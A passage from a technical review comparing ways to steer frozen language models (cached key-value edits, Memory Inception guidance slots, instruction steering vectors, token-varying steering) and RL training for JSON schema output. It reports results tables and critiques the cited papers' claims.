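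Kang and Kim found keys more effective than values, while Belitsky and colleagues mostly left keys unchanged. These results may be compatible, because most current models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. Multiplying a key by a number preserves that rotation, but adding a difference between keys from other positions can disrupt it. Positive prompts contain worked reasoning, which makes them longer than negative ones, so the last tokens of the two are at different positions.

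### Facts and style in one cache

*Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) reports such a failure. Adding key differences at full strength left only 27% of outputs coherent, so Pustovit edits only the values, which models don't rotate. The method is meant to store facts and a style in the same cache.

The model processes the facts once, and the software saves their keys and values without any vector arithmetic. These keys and values are the same as they would be if the facts were at the front of a full prompt. On 700 questions, the saved cache and the ordinary prompt gave identical answers.

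Like cache steering, Pustovit's method controls style with a difference between cached values. To encourage careful programming, Pustovit subtracted the values for careless code from those for careful code. At a strength of 2, this raised Qwen3-8B's error-handling score from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9, while putting the code examples in the prompt as text gave 3.67. At a strength of 3, only 20% of the outputs were valid code, a much sharper limit on strength than Belitsky and colleagues found. This may be because Pustovit's formula seems to change the whole stored cache rather than just one position.

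Two styles combined surprisingly well. Adding a vector for careful code to one for documentation kept most of the documentation effect and slightly increased error handling. The test covered only 15 programming tasks, so the result may not hold for other pairs of styles.

Pustovit then put stored facts and a vector for formal, detailed writing into one cache and asked 200 questions:

| Strength of the style vector | Correct answers | Average length in words |
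|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 35 |
| 0.7 | 73.0% | 45 |
| 1.0 | 67.0% | 49 |
| 2.0 | 40.5% | 55 |

At strengths up to 0.7, the style did not reduce accuracy, but it was also mild. At 2.0, the best strength for Qwen's programming style, accuracy fell by 32 points. Supplying both the facts and the style as text gave 77.5% accuracy and a length of 48 words, better than the cache at any strength. But the cache avoids processing the same text again for each question.

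That saving is largest when an operator can store many facts separately and combine them on demand, but this lowers accuracy. *EASE-KV* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that require several facts at once. A frozen Qwen2.5-7B answered 79.5% correctly when later facts could attend to earlier ones during encoding, and 54.5% when they could not. With memories from long conversations, separately stored entries scored 31.2%, compared with 51.6% for the same memories as text. Pustovit lost six points by joining two caches directly, and recovered them by processing the second set of facts after the first. But the second set then depends on the first, so the operator can no longer swap it freely.

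## Memory Inception: guidance stored as extra attention slots

Pustovit's saved cache stores the keys and values of a text at every layer, so the model answers exactly as if the text were in the prompt. *Memory Inception*, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, stores them at only a few layers. The text is guidance, such as a description of a formal tone or a checklist for physics problems, and it never appears in the conversation. Using fewer layers saves memory, and an operator can replace the guidance without rewriting the prompt. But the output no longer matches the output from a prompt with the same text, so only experiments can show whether the guidance still works.

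### From text to slots

The software wraps the guidance in a template, such as a hidden note to the model, and runs it through the frozen model. At each selected layer it takes the hidden state $h_m$ of every guidance token, drops those of the wrapper, and applies the model's own normalisation and its key and value matrices:

$$k_m = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_m), \qquad v_m = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_m)$$

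Each key-value pair is a slot, and the slots from one piece of guidance form a bank. The frozen model computes these slots itself, so they resemble the keys and values it normally processes. LlaMaVAE needed a trained projection to make its slots. The bank also includes slots from copies of the guidance in other wrappers, so a short description can produce hundreds of slots.

Position is a complication, because models that rotate keys by position rotate queries too, so the match between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A key rotated for position 40 would be in the wrong place once the conversation reached token 4,000. Liu and colleagues therefore store the key before rotation, $\tilde k_m$, and compare it with the current query before rotation, $\bar q_t$:

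$$s_{t,m} = \frac{\langle \bar q_t,\, \tilde k_m\rangle}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Every slot then behaves as if it were at the current token's position, however long the conversation gets. But attention cannot use distance to tell the first item of a list from the fifth. The hidden states may still contain some of that order, because the model processed the text in sequence. Lu and colleagues also store unrotated keys, but keep the order by giving them real positions when inserting them.

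To choose the layers, the researchers run calibration prompts with two banks, one describing the desired behaviour and the other its opposite. They score each attention head, or each group of heads that shares keys:

$$a = \max_j \frac{q^\top k_j^{+}}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \max_j \frac{q^\top k_j^{-}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $k_j^+$ are the keys of the desired bank and $k_j^-$ are those of the opposite bank. The software keeps the highest-scoring heads in each layer, combines their scores to rank the layers, keeps the highest-ranked layers, and then freezes this choice. The score measures only how well queries match the guidance, so a head could score highly and still have little effect on the answer.

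There is little evidence that choosing layers this way works better than choosing them at random. The paper doesn't compare the two, and its appendix lists a fully controlled test of how many layers to use, and which ones, as unfinished. In one experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, attaching the bank to a single layer made the model's writing more agreeable, but the neuroticism score stayed negative with fewer than ten layers. Pustovit's results indirectly support using only some layers. In Qwen3-8B, style vectors in the middle third of the layers worked as well as vectors in all of them, while vectors in the last third had almost no effect.

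### Competition with the prompt

Memory Inception avoids the dilution that cut an ordinary slot's share of the attention from 66.5% to 6.7% in the earlier example. It makes whole banks compete, with the prompt and conversation counting as one bank. For a bank $b$ with $M_b$ slots, it computes

$$\beta_b = \log\Big(\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{m=1}^{M_b} e^{s_{t,m}}\Big) + c_b, \qquad \pi_b = \frac{e^{\beta_b}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\beta_{b'}}}$$

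where $c_b$ is an adjustable gain. Attention works as usual within each bank, and the layer mixes the banks' outputs in the proportions $\pi_b$.

The factor $1/M_b$ makes a bank's share depend on how well its slots match the query on average, not on how many slots it has. With no gain, the slot in the example would get 79.9% of the attention against two tokens and 87.9% against 101. Guidance should therefore not fade just because the conversation is long.

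When there is also a bank for the opposite behaviour, the gains depend on the gap $\Delta$ between the two banks' evidence before any gain:

$$c_+ = \rho\,\lambda_+\,\sigma(\gamma\Delta), \qquad c_- = -\rho\,\lambda_-\,\sigma(-\gamma\Delta)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is the layer's gain, and $\lambda_+$, $\lambda_-$ and $\gamma$ set the strength. The penalty on the opposite bank is largest when the current query matches that bank best, which is useful when the model is about to return to a style the user no longer wants.

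The Qwen3 experiments only approximate these formulas. The serving software keeps the prompt's cache separate, so Liu and colleagues replace the prompt's evidence with an artificial score for a single slot. They don't say how they set that score, which determines how much attention shifts from the conversation to the guidance.

### How much memory the slots save

A prompt of $T$ tokens stores a key-value pair for each token at all $L$ layers, while a bank of $S$ slots needs them at only $L_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ layers:

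$$\text{saving} = \frac{L\,T}{L_{\mathrm{ctrl}}\,S}$$

A 100-token guidance prompt in Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 4,800 key-value pairs. A bank of 100 slots at five layers stores 500, which is 9.6 times fewer.

The saving disappears if the bank is much longer than the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, guidance for a warm tone used 498 slots at each of six layers, or 2,988 pairs. A 62-token prompt stores about as many across all 48 layers, and that is more than enough tokens to ask for a warm tone.

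The paper reports storage savings of 60 to 118 times for its physics checklists. Using five layers instead of 48 accounts for only a factor of 9.6, and the researchers attribute the rest to compressing the prompt into fewer slots. But their method makes a slot for every guidance token and then adds more from the wrapped copies, so it's unclear how a long checklist could shrink about twelvefold. The savings are calculated, and the paper includes no measurements of GPU memory or speed.

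### Personality in questionnaires and in writing

The researchers compared the slots with a prompt containing the same guidance and with CAA (contrastive activation addition), which adds a steering vector to the hidden states. They steered two models towards each of the Big Five personality traits and had them rate 50 questionnaire statements from 1 to 5. The score is the change in the intended trait minus the average absolute change in the other four. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged the same traits in the models' free writing.

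| Test and model | Prompt | CAA | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Questionnaire, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Free writing, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Free writing, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |

The slots changed questionnaire scores less than the prompt did. In Llama, they moved the intended trait by an average of 0.98 points and the other traits by 0.205, compared with 1.10 and 0.455 for the prompt. Results varied widely between traits. For example, the prompt raised Llama's extraversion by 1.9 points, while the slots raised it by only 0.2.

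The winner on each model changes between the questionnaire and the writing test. Two other studies make this less surprising. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' questionnaire answers and human ratings of their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that self-reported traits did not consistently predict what models did in other tasks. The writing test is therefore more relevant to controlling output.

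But the writing test has its own problems. Unsteered Llama gets a "drift" of 0.98 on the other traits, even though a model cannot drift from itself. That part of the score must therefore include something besides the side effects of steering. The Qwen3 trait scores are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each averages only six answers.

### Changing the guidance during a conversation

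The most distinctive test changes the desired style partway through a conversation. Liu and colleagues wrote 204 dialogues of 8, 16 or 24 turns about problems such as a software outage or a distant friend. At turn 5, 9 or 13, the user asks for a new style, for example to "be more anxious, worried, and uncertain from here on". The software then swaps in a bank for the new style and can use the old style for the opposite bank. GPT-4o-mini scores the later answers for both styles and for quality, meaning how useful, specific and relevant they are. Alignment is the new style's score minus the old one's.

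On Qwen3, the slots reached an alignment of 0.816, compared with 0.438 for a prompt at the start, but quality fell from 8.54 to 7.75. On Llama, CAA scored highest at 1.554, followed by the slots at 1.516 and the prompt at 1.178.

The comparison with the initial prompt favours the slots, because the researchers updated the bank but not the prompt. An operator could also replace the prompt. The appendix includes this replaced-prompt condition for Qwen3, with results for 18 combinations of style change and dialogue length. The last two columns below are simple averages of those results.

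| Method on Qwen3 | Main alignment | Main quality | Appendix alignment | Appendix quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written at the start | 0.438 | 8.54 | 0.39 | 8.5 |
| CAA | 0.526 | 8.44 | 0.81 | 8.4 |
| Slots | 0.816 | 7.75 | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| Prompt replaced at the change | – | – | 0.84 | 8.1 |

In the appendix results, the slots no longer lead, and both CAA and a replaced prompt give better answers. The paper doesn't explain why its two sets of results differ. Unequal group sizes could account for some of the difference, but probably not for a full point of quality. The slots did clearly best at changing an assertive style to a warm one, with an alignment of about 2.0, compared with 1.2 for a replaced prompt. In changing a dismissive style to an anxious one in 24-turn dialogues, the quality of their answers fell to 3.98, compared with 6.99 for a replaced prompt.

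The guidance may reduce quality by drawing attention away from the conversation. In the warm-tone example, the bank took 91.1% of the attention in the selected heads, so those heads passed on less than a tenth of what they would otherwise have taken from the conversation. Lowering the gain would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The slots were also meant to keep their effect after long stretches of text in the opposite style. To test this, the researchers put 8,000 to 24,000 tokens of such text before each dialogue. On Qwen3, the slots preserved the difficult dismissive and anxious styles better than a prompt did, though with somewhat lower quality. On Llama, the prompt preserved the dismissive style better, scoring 8.45 out of 10 after 24,000 tokens, compared with 3.92 for the slots.

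### What remains after a swap

Removing a bank takes away its slots, but the conversation's cached keys and values still reflect it, because the model computed them while the bank was active. The earlier answers also remain in the transcript as examples of the old style.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured a similar effect with facts. They gave models a history containing a record and a later correction, then hid the old record in the cache. Qwen3-32B answered 84.2% of questions about the current facts correctly. Recomputing all the later cache entries with the old record hidden raised this to 95.7%, but lowered accuracy on questions about the past from 82.3% to 44.8%. The later entries had evidently kept information from the hidden record. Old guidance may leave similar traces, and removing them would require processing the conversation again, so swapping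 guidance would lose some of its speed advantage.

Keeping the old version but giving it less weight can help. Lu and colleagues stored old and updated facts together and asked a frozen Qwen2.5-7B about the current state. It answered 56.9% of the questions correctly. Raising the attention scores of recent facts and lowering those of old ones increased accuracy to 76.4%, close to the 77.8% the model scored with dated text in the prompt. Memory Inception's penalty on the old style works similarly.

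Several banks can be active at once, so an operator could in principle combine one for tone with another for procedure. The dialogue experiments test something narrower, using a desired style and its opposite rather than two independent requests. Choosing which bank to emphasize is also difficult. When Lu and colleagues used known labels to boost the relevant memories and weaken the rest, accuracy on a set of controlled questions rose from 44.5% to 75.0%. Boosting only the memory most similar to the question lowered accuracy to 30.0%, because some questions required a linking fact that didn't resemble them.

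Memory Inception requires no training, but someone has to write the guidance, collect calibration prompts, and choose the gains and the number of layers. Liu and colleagues warn that operators could use the guidance to influence users covertly, since it doesn't appear in the transcript. They recommend disclosing its use and keeping logs of the banks.

### Physics and mathematics

The reasoning tests come closest to controlling the form of an explanation. GPT-5.5 turned a few solved problems from each subject into general advice, with no equations or answers. The advice for optics, for example, is to decide whether wavelength and phase matter before choosing a method. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same advice either as slots or as a prompt.

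On PHYSICS, a set of university-level problems, the slots scored 76.9%, compared with 75.4% for the prompt and 73.9% with no advice. The test covered six subjects, with up to 100 questions each, and the model answered with its long reasoning mode on and off. The slots did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of subject and mode. The lead over the prompt is small and the paper gives no margins of error, but luck is a less likely explanation because the lead is consistent across subjects.

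On HARDMath, a set of applied mathematics problems, the prompt did best:

| Problems | No advice | Prompt | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.8% | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| Differential equations | 13.0% | 20.4% | 25.9% |
| Polynomial roots | 19.0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Laplace integrals, second group | 83.3% | 96.7% | 73.3% |

The paper's abstract claims that the slots outperform prompting on HARDMath, but the paper's own results contradict this. The researchers suggest that a visible prompt works better when the exact wording of the advice matters. If so, the slots may work poorly for schemas, where a program may reject a field name with one wrong letter.

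The researchers also checked whether steering Qwen3's style damaged other abilities. Across six styles, the slots lowered its score on 200 school mathematics problems by 1.5 to 3 points and changed its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by at most 0.4 points. Prompts for the same styles lowered the mathematics score by 1 to 6 points and the MMLU score by up to 6.2. The tests are small, but they give no sign that the slots do more damage than a prompt.

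### What is missing for structured output

None of these experiments requires JSON, a table, a fixed length or a particular layout. The style tests measure tone. The physics advice describes a procedure, but the graders scored the answers, not whether the model followed the steps. A higher score could therefore come from better physics with no change in the form of the explanation.

A schema would be a harder test for Memory Inception. The method's slots have no positions relative to one another and exist at only a few layers, whereas a record that follows a schema needs exact field names in a particular order. Pustovit also reports 0% accuracy on structured generation tasks when the cached text lacked the model's usual chat markers, although the same mistake lowered scores on factual questions by only 6 to 7 points. Memory Inception normally drops the slots for the wrapper around its guidance,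 though the model processes that wrapper before computing the remaining slots. To test whether any of this matters, one could put a list of required fields in a bank, put the same list in a prompt, and compare how many valid records each produces.

Liu and colleagues call their method a training-free alternative to fine-tuning for reasoning, but they didn't run SFT, LoRA or RLHF as a baseline. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, which for Llama included SFT and RLHF, so the results don't show how well the slots would work without that training.

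## Instruction vectors: format, length and wording through hidden states

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tested steering vectors on instructions that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters or in at most three sentences. They computed a vector for each instruction from the model's hidden states and added it to those states while the frozen model generated its answer. The method needs example prompts but no training.

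### From prompt pairs to capital letters

To get a vector for capital letters, the researchers pair each request with a copy that also contains the instruction. One prompt might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other would add that the whole answer must be in capitals. The model processes both. At layer $l$, the researchers record the hidden state of the last token, $x_{i,l}$ without the instruction and $x^+_{i,l}$ with it. They average the difference over $N$ pairs and scale the result to length one:

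$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^+_{i,l} - x_{i,l}\big), \qquad u_l = \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

Cache steering averages over similar pairs, but it edits one cached token once. Stolfo and colleagues change the hidden state $h$ of every token, at a single layer:

$$h' = h + c\,u_l, \qquad c = \bar z - h^\top u_l$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of $x_{i,l}^{+\top} u_l$, which measures how far the hidden states point along $u_l$ when the prompt contains the instruction. The software sets every token's value along $u_l$ to $\bar z$. If $\bar z$ is 30, it adds 18 units of $u_l$ to a token at 12 and subtracts 5 from a token at 35.

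The researchers choose the layer by testing several on eight validation prompts per format. They reject any layer that produces some outputs with unusually low perplexity under GPT-2, since very predictable text is often repetitive. From the remaining layers, they pick the one whose outputs follow the instruction most often. If no layer does better than the unsteered model, they don't steer.

The researchers chose layer 28 for the capitals vector in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives the highest scores to tokens such as "PRO", "FOR" and "AND", so the vector seems to encode capitals. When asked for a story about a film villain called Wan Wan, the steered model wrote in capitals as intended, but by item 14 of its list it was alternating between two sentences about her redemption. The researchers picked this output, one of the worst,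 to show how steering can fail.

### Obedience with and without the written instruction

Most of the tests use IFEval, a public set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a script can check. The format tests use 163 of these prompts, including requests to answer in a particular language. Stolfo and colleagues ran them on the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

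With no instruction in the prompt, the models matched the required format about 10% of the time by accident, for example when a short answer contained no commas. The vectors raised this to about 30%. Written instructions alone worked 60% to 90% of the time, so a written instruction is the better first choice for an operator who can put one in the prompt. Adding a vector to the written instruction clearly improved results in two of the four models.

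Vectors did better on letter case, producing all-lowercase and all-capital answers more reliably than written instructions did in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the same kind of vector on the larger Gemma. The vector got 95.56% of answers into lowercase, compared with 80% for the written instruction, but it got 65.52% into capitals, compared with 70.11% for the written instruction.

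A general obedience vector doesn't seem to work as a substitute for vectors built for specific instructions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steered three models along a direction associated with prompt compliance and tested them on IFEval. Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.2%, and a small Qwen model's fell by more than half. A larger Qwen model's accuracy rose by about two points.

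Stolfo and colleagues also checked whether steered responses were still useful. GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency covers the political climate of the time. It then answered them for each response, without being told about the format instruction. The quality score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Steering lowered this score slightly, about as much as adding the written instruction did. Some answers got much worse. When asked about the thirteen colonies, steered Phi-3 listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among them, and its score fell from 0.8 to 0. The format checks cannot catch errors like this. The check for numbered sections doesn't test whether the sections contain any text, so choosing a layer by this check's results can favour steering that is too strong.

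### Length and individual words

Length suits a vector well because a user can want more or less of it. Instead of computing a vector for every possible limit, Stolfo and colleagues made one for conciseness from prompts with and without phrases like "Be concise". They then set the strength $c$ by hand. Phi-3's plot for a film about dreams, fist fights and superpowers shrank as they increased it:

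| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The strength does not correspond to a particular number of sentences, so a user who needs exactly three has to state the number in the prompt. On 200 requests that set a maximum of one to five sentences, adding the vector at a strength of 20 made Phi-3 keep to the limit significantly more often for each of the five maximums.

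*How Much is Left?* (2026) found a direction for length by training a linear probe to predict how many tokens of an answer remain. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems averaged 227 tokens. Adding the direction at layer 24 changed that average to between 155 and 283, depending on the strength. Adding it at earlier layers was less reliable. At layer 16, the strongest push towards short answers made a quarter of the answers run on until the software cut them off. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct.

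Average length can also be misleading when a vector is meant to lengthen answers, because a model stuck in a loop produces very long text. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) therefore measures length only on answers that did not fail and reports the failure rate separately.

To control wording, Stolfo and colleagues computed a new vector for each word from just 20 requests. Adding it made Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma include the required word more often. Excluding words was harder. A vector made from the instruction not to use "fish" raised the probability of "fish", presumably because the instruction mentions the word. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. When told to explain the steps of a procedure without using the word "step", Phi-3 still wrote "By following these steps". With the subtraction, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

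Stronger subtraction removed more of the unwanted words but gradually lowered the quality score. The best strength also varied between models and layers, so the researchers had to search for it.

### Combining vectors and moving them to another model

Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 to follow two instructions at once. One test combined a format with a length limit, and another combined lowercase text with an excluded word. Steering improved adherence to both instructions in each test. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best, because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed. They expect conflicting instructions to cause problems but didn't test any.

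Larger combinations appear to work less well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing traits, up to four at a time. As more vectors were added, the traits became weaker and the text less coherent, and none of the combination methods tested avoided this. Even single vectors lost much of their effect when the task changed to summarising or writing emails. The vectors controlled style rather than checkable formats, but an operator who wants to set tone, length and layout together faces the same problem.

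A vector computed from one model can sometimes work in a related model. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, may represent an instruction less clearly than their instruction-tuned versions do. Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from the tuned Gemma models and added them to the base models of the same size. Both base models then followed the format instructions better. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, the transferred vectors worked better than vectors computed from that model itself. Stolfo and colleagues did not test transfer between model families or sizes, where the hidden states may not correspond at all.

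### Why a nested schema is harder

A fixed vector is better suited to producing capital letters than nested JSON, because the preference for capitals is the same at every token, while JSON needs different symbols at different positions.

The problem is easiest to show at the last layer. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector $\delta$ there changes the token scores from $Wh$ to $Wh + W\delta$, where $W$ is the output matrix. Each token's score therefore shifts by an amount that is the same at every position. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of an opening brace, which multiplies its odds by about 20. This raises the probability of a brace from 50% to 95% at a place where it belongs, but also from 1% to 17% at a place where it would break the record. With 30 places of the second kind in a record, the model would almost certainly make an error.

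This argument is weaker for a vector added at an earlier layer, because the remaining layers can adapt the vector's effect to the context. The argument therefore doesn't show how well a vector would handle a schema.

The layer search by Stolfo and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. The table shows in how many of the four models they found at least one layer where the vector helped without a written instruction.

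| Format | Models in which a layer helped |
|---|---|
| All capitals, all lowercase, some words in capitals, no commas, bullet points, highlighted phrases | 4 |
| Whole answer in quotation marks | 3 |
| JSON, or a title in double angle brackets | 1 |
| Numbered sections, a set closing sentence, or one of three set replies | 0 |

The formats in the first row apply throughout an answer or can recur almost anywhere, while most of the others need particular text at a particular place. The title vector sometimes made the model print angle brackets repeatedly, as one would expect from a vector applied constantly. But each format had only eight validation prompts, and position is not the only difficulty. For instance, the required closing sentence changes from prompt to prompt, so an average over prompts cannot contain it.

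Results for JSON also conflict. Stolfo and colleagues found no helpful layer in the larger Gemma, while Xie got valid JSON from the same model 97.56% of the time, again without a written instruction. The two studies used different layers and strengths. Stolfo and colleagues also cut validation answers off at 384 tokens, and a JSON record without its closing brace is invalid, so they may have rejected layers that worked. On the other hand, all of Xie's outputs began with the word "fastjson", which a strict parser would reject, so the validity check presumably skipped that word.

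Both tests accept any valid JSON, even a single field that holds the whole answer. Producing the five named fields of a hospital record would be much harder, and neither paper tests anything similar.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The prompt asked for a JSON record with three fields. The model had to copy a document into one field, and steering had to produce a different behaviour in each of the other two. No fixed steering strength worked well for both behaviours, and strengths large enough to have an effect often broke the JSON. When the strength varied with the context, the same vectors produced both behaviours in every model tested and left the schema intact.

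This supports the argument that a constant vector cannot steer parts of a record differently. But the written prompt supplied the schema, so we still don't know whether a vector could.

### Strength that varies by token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a written instruction changes a model's hidden states and tried to reproduce that change. They took an answer the model had written with an instruction in its prompt and ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction. The difference between the two runs' hidden states at each token is the instruction's contribution at that token.

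In their examples, which used personality traits, this contribution varied a lot. It was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have gone either way, and close to zero at many other tokens. The formula of Stolfo and colleagues also adds a different amount at each token, but only to bring every token to the same level. Heyman and Vandeputte instead learn where to intervene:

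$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h + b)\,z$$

The vector $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters that set how much of the vector each token gets. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the software adds nothing at a token where $w^\top h + b$ is −2 and adds $3\alpha z$ where it is 3.

This version needs training, though the model itself stays frozen. The model first answers prompts that contain the instruction, and the researchers keep the answers that obey it, preferring coherent ones. They then train $w$, $b$ and $z$ to make those answers likely without the instruction. They also tried training the module to reproduce the instruction's hidden states, but this mostly worked less well for formats. For several formats, a single direction could not reproduce the written instruction's effect.

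They repeated the format tests of Stolfo and colleagues on the same four models. The table gives the percentage of instructions the models followed, averaged over instruction types.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Vector of Stolfo and colleagues | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
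| Trained vector, varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Trained vectors, varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Written instruction and varying strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

At a single layer, varying the vector's strength helps a lot. Training alone can't explain this, because the fixed vector had the same training objective and barely worked. With vectors at every layer, the advantage is smaller, and in Mistral the fixed vectors did better. Later layers may already adapt a fixed vector's effect to the context, as in the argument about JSON.

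When each method is used alone, written instructions still beat steering in two of the four models, partly because five of the format types include a detail that changes with each prompt, such as the number of sections, which a single vector cannot encode. Without those types, steering with varying strength at all layers beat the written instruction in three models. In the larger Gemma it still lost, 78.1% to 85.4%, and made the text noticeably less coherent.

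The last row is probably the most useful for an operator. Adding a varying vector to a written instruction raised instruction-following by 7 to 24 points but lowered coherence by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale.

Kang and Kim's method, which strengthens a written instruction and checks each token for plausibility, also varies its strength during generation. On IFEval, it raised the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%. Every fixed strength they tried did worse than the varying one, and the stronger ones did much worse. Adding their plausibility check to two older steering methods reduced the damage those methods caused.

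Xie tried a simpler schedule for mathematics, in which the steering strength starts high and decays as the answer gets longer. Constant steering at high strength made the model repeat "Since" endlessly, and the decay prevented this. But the benefit came almost entirely from the opening word. On school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 18.88% with the decaying vector and 18.43% when Xie only put "Since" at the start of the answer. Decaying steering might therefore be enough for numbered steps, where the first step sets the pattern. It would suit capital letters less well, because the model has to keep using them until the answer ends.

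### Running vectors in production

Companies usually serve language models with software such as vLLM, which processes many requests together and is not designed to let users steer a model by changing its hidden states. Research tools for steering mostly run on slower software. EasySteer, an open-source system by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), adds steering to vLLM by wrapping each layer of the model in code that changes the hidden states as they leave the layer, so developers don't have to rewrite each model's code.

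Xu and colleagues measured generation speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU. They used vectors of zeros, which added computation without changing the answers. In batches of long answers, the model produced 7,563 tokens per second without steering, 7,074 with one vector at all 28 layers, and 6,854 with three vectors at all layers. Two older steering tools reached 653 and 317 tokens per second. The overhead was larger for short answers, at 12% for one vector and 19% for three.

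Steering one layer increased the time per token by about 16% for a single request with a long answer. Belitsky and colleagues measured an increase of roughly 50% with a larger model on different hardware.

An operator can also restrict a vector to certain tokens or positions, and choose whether vectors applied at the same position add up or one takes priority. This could help with structured output. For example, a conciseness vector could apply only from the colon that begins a free-text field to the end of that field, so that the unsteered model writes the field names and braces. Xu and colleagues list format control among the uses of their library, but their experiments measure hallucination and overlong reasoning, so the effect on a schema remains untested.

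## Training a model to obey a schema with SFT and reinforcement learning

Training a model's weights improves its ability to fill in a nested schema, and the most direct way is SFT on schemas paired with correct records. Nobody has yet shown that a steering vector alone can make a frozen model fill in such a schema.

### What the SFT loss does not check

A low SFT loss does not guarantee a valid record. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to every token of a 300-token record. Its loss is only about 0.001 per token, but its chance of sampling all 300 tokens correctly is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. Some of the errors would be harmless, such as a different adjective in a description, but others would make the record invalid. The loss also penalises valid records that differ from the example, for instance by listing two fields in the opposite order.

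Good examples are also hard to get. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema library. They filtered out the broken ones and used the remaining 40,706 to form a benchmark called SchemaBench. The schemas average about 36,000 characters and nest about 17 levels deep. The researchers tried to produce matching records with automatic generators and by prompting models, but neither method worked at scale for the complex schemas. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it doesn't need correct records, only a program that can check the model's output.

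### Five rewards for a recipe

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write recipes as JSON with fields for ingredients, steps and nutrition. They add up five rewards:

| Reward | What the program checks | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output parses as JSON | 0 or 1 | 1.0 |
| Structure | Every required field name is present | 0 or 1 | 1.0 |
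| Format | The output has a code block (0.5) and the label "json" (0.3) | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | Word overlap with a reference recipe | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Length | The output is too short or too long | −0.1 or 0 | 0.1 |

A perfect answer earns 2.9. The first two rewards dominate, so an answer that parses and has every field beats one with the right words in the wrong form. (A strict parser would reject the code block's own markers, so the checker presumably removes them first.)

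The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ answers. The program scores them, giving rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and converts each into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here is an invented example with four answers to one prompt, all of acceptable length:

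| Sampled answer | Validity | Structure | Format | Correctness | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, valid record | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | +1.29 |
| Valid record with no nutrition field | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | +0.06 |
| All fields, but no final brace | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.17 |
| Recipe in ordinary prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.52 |

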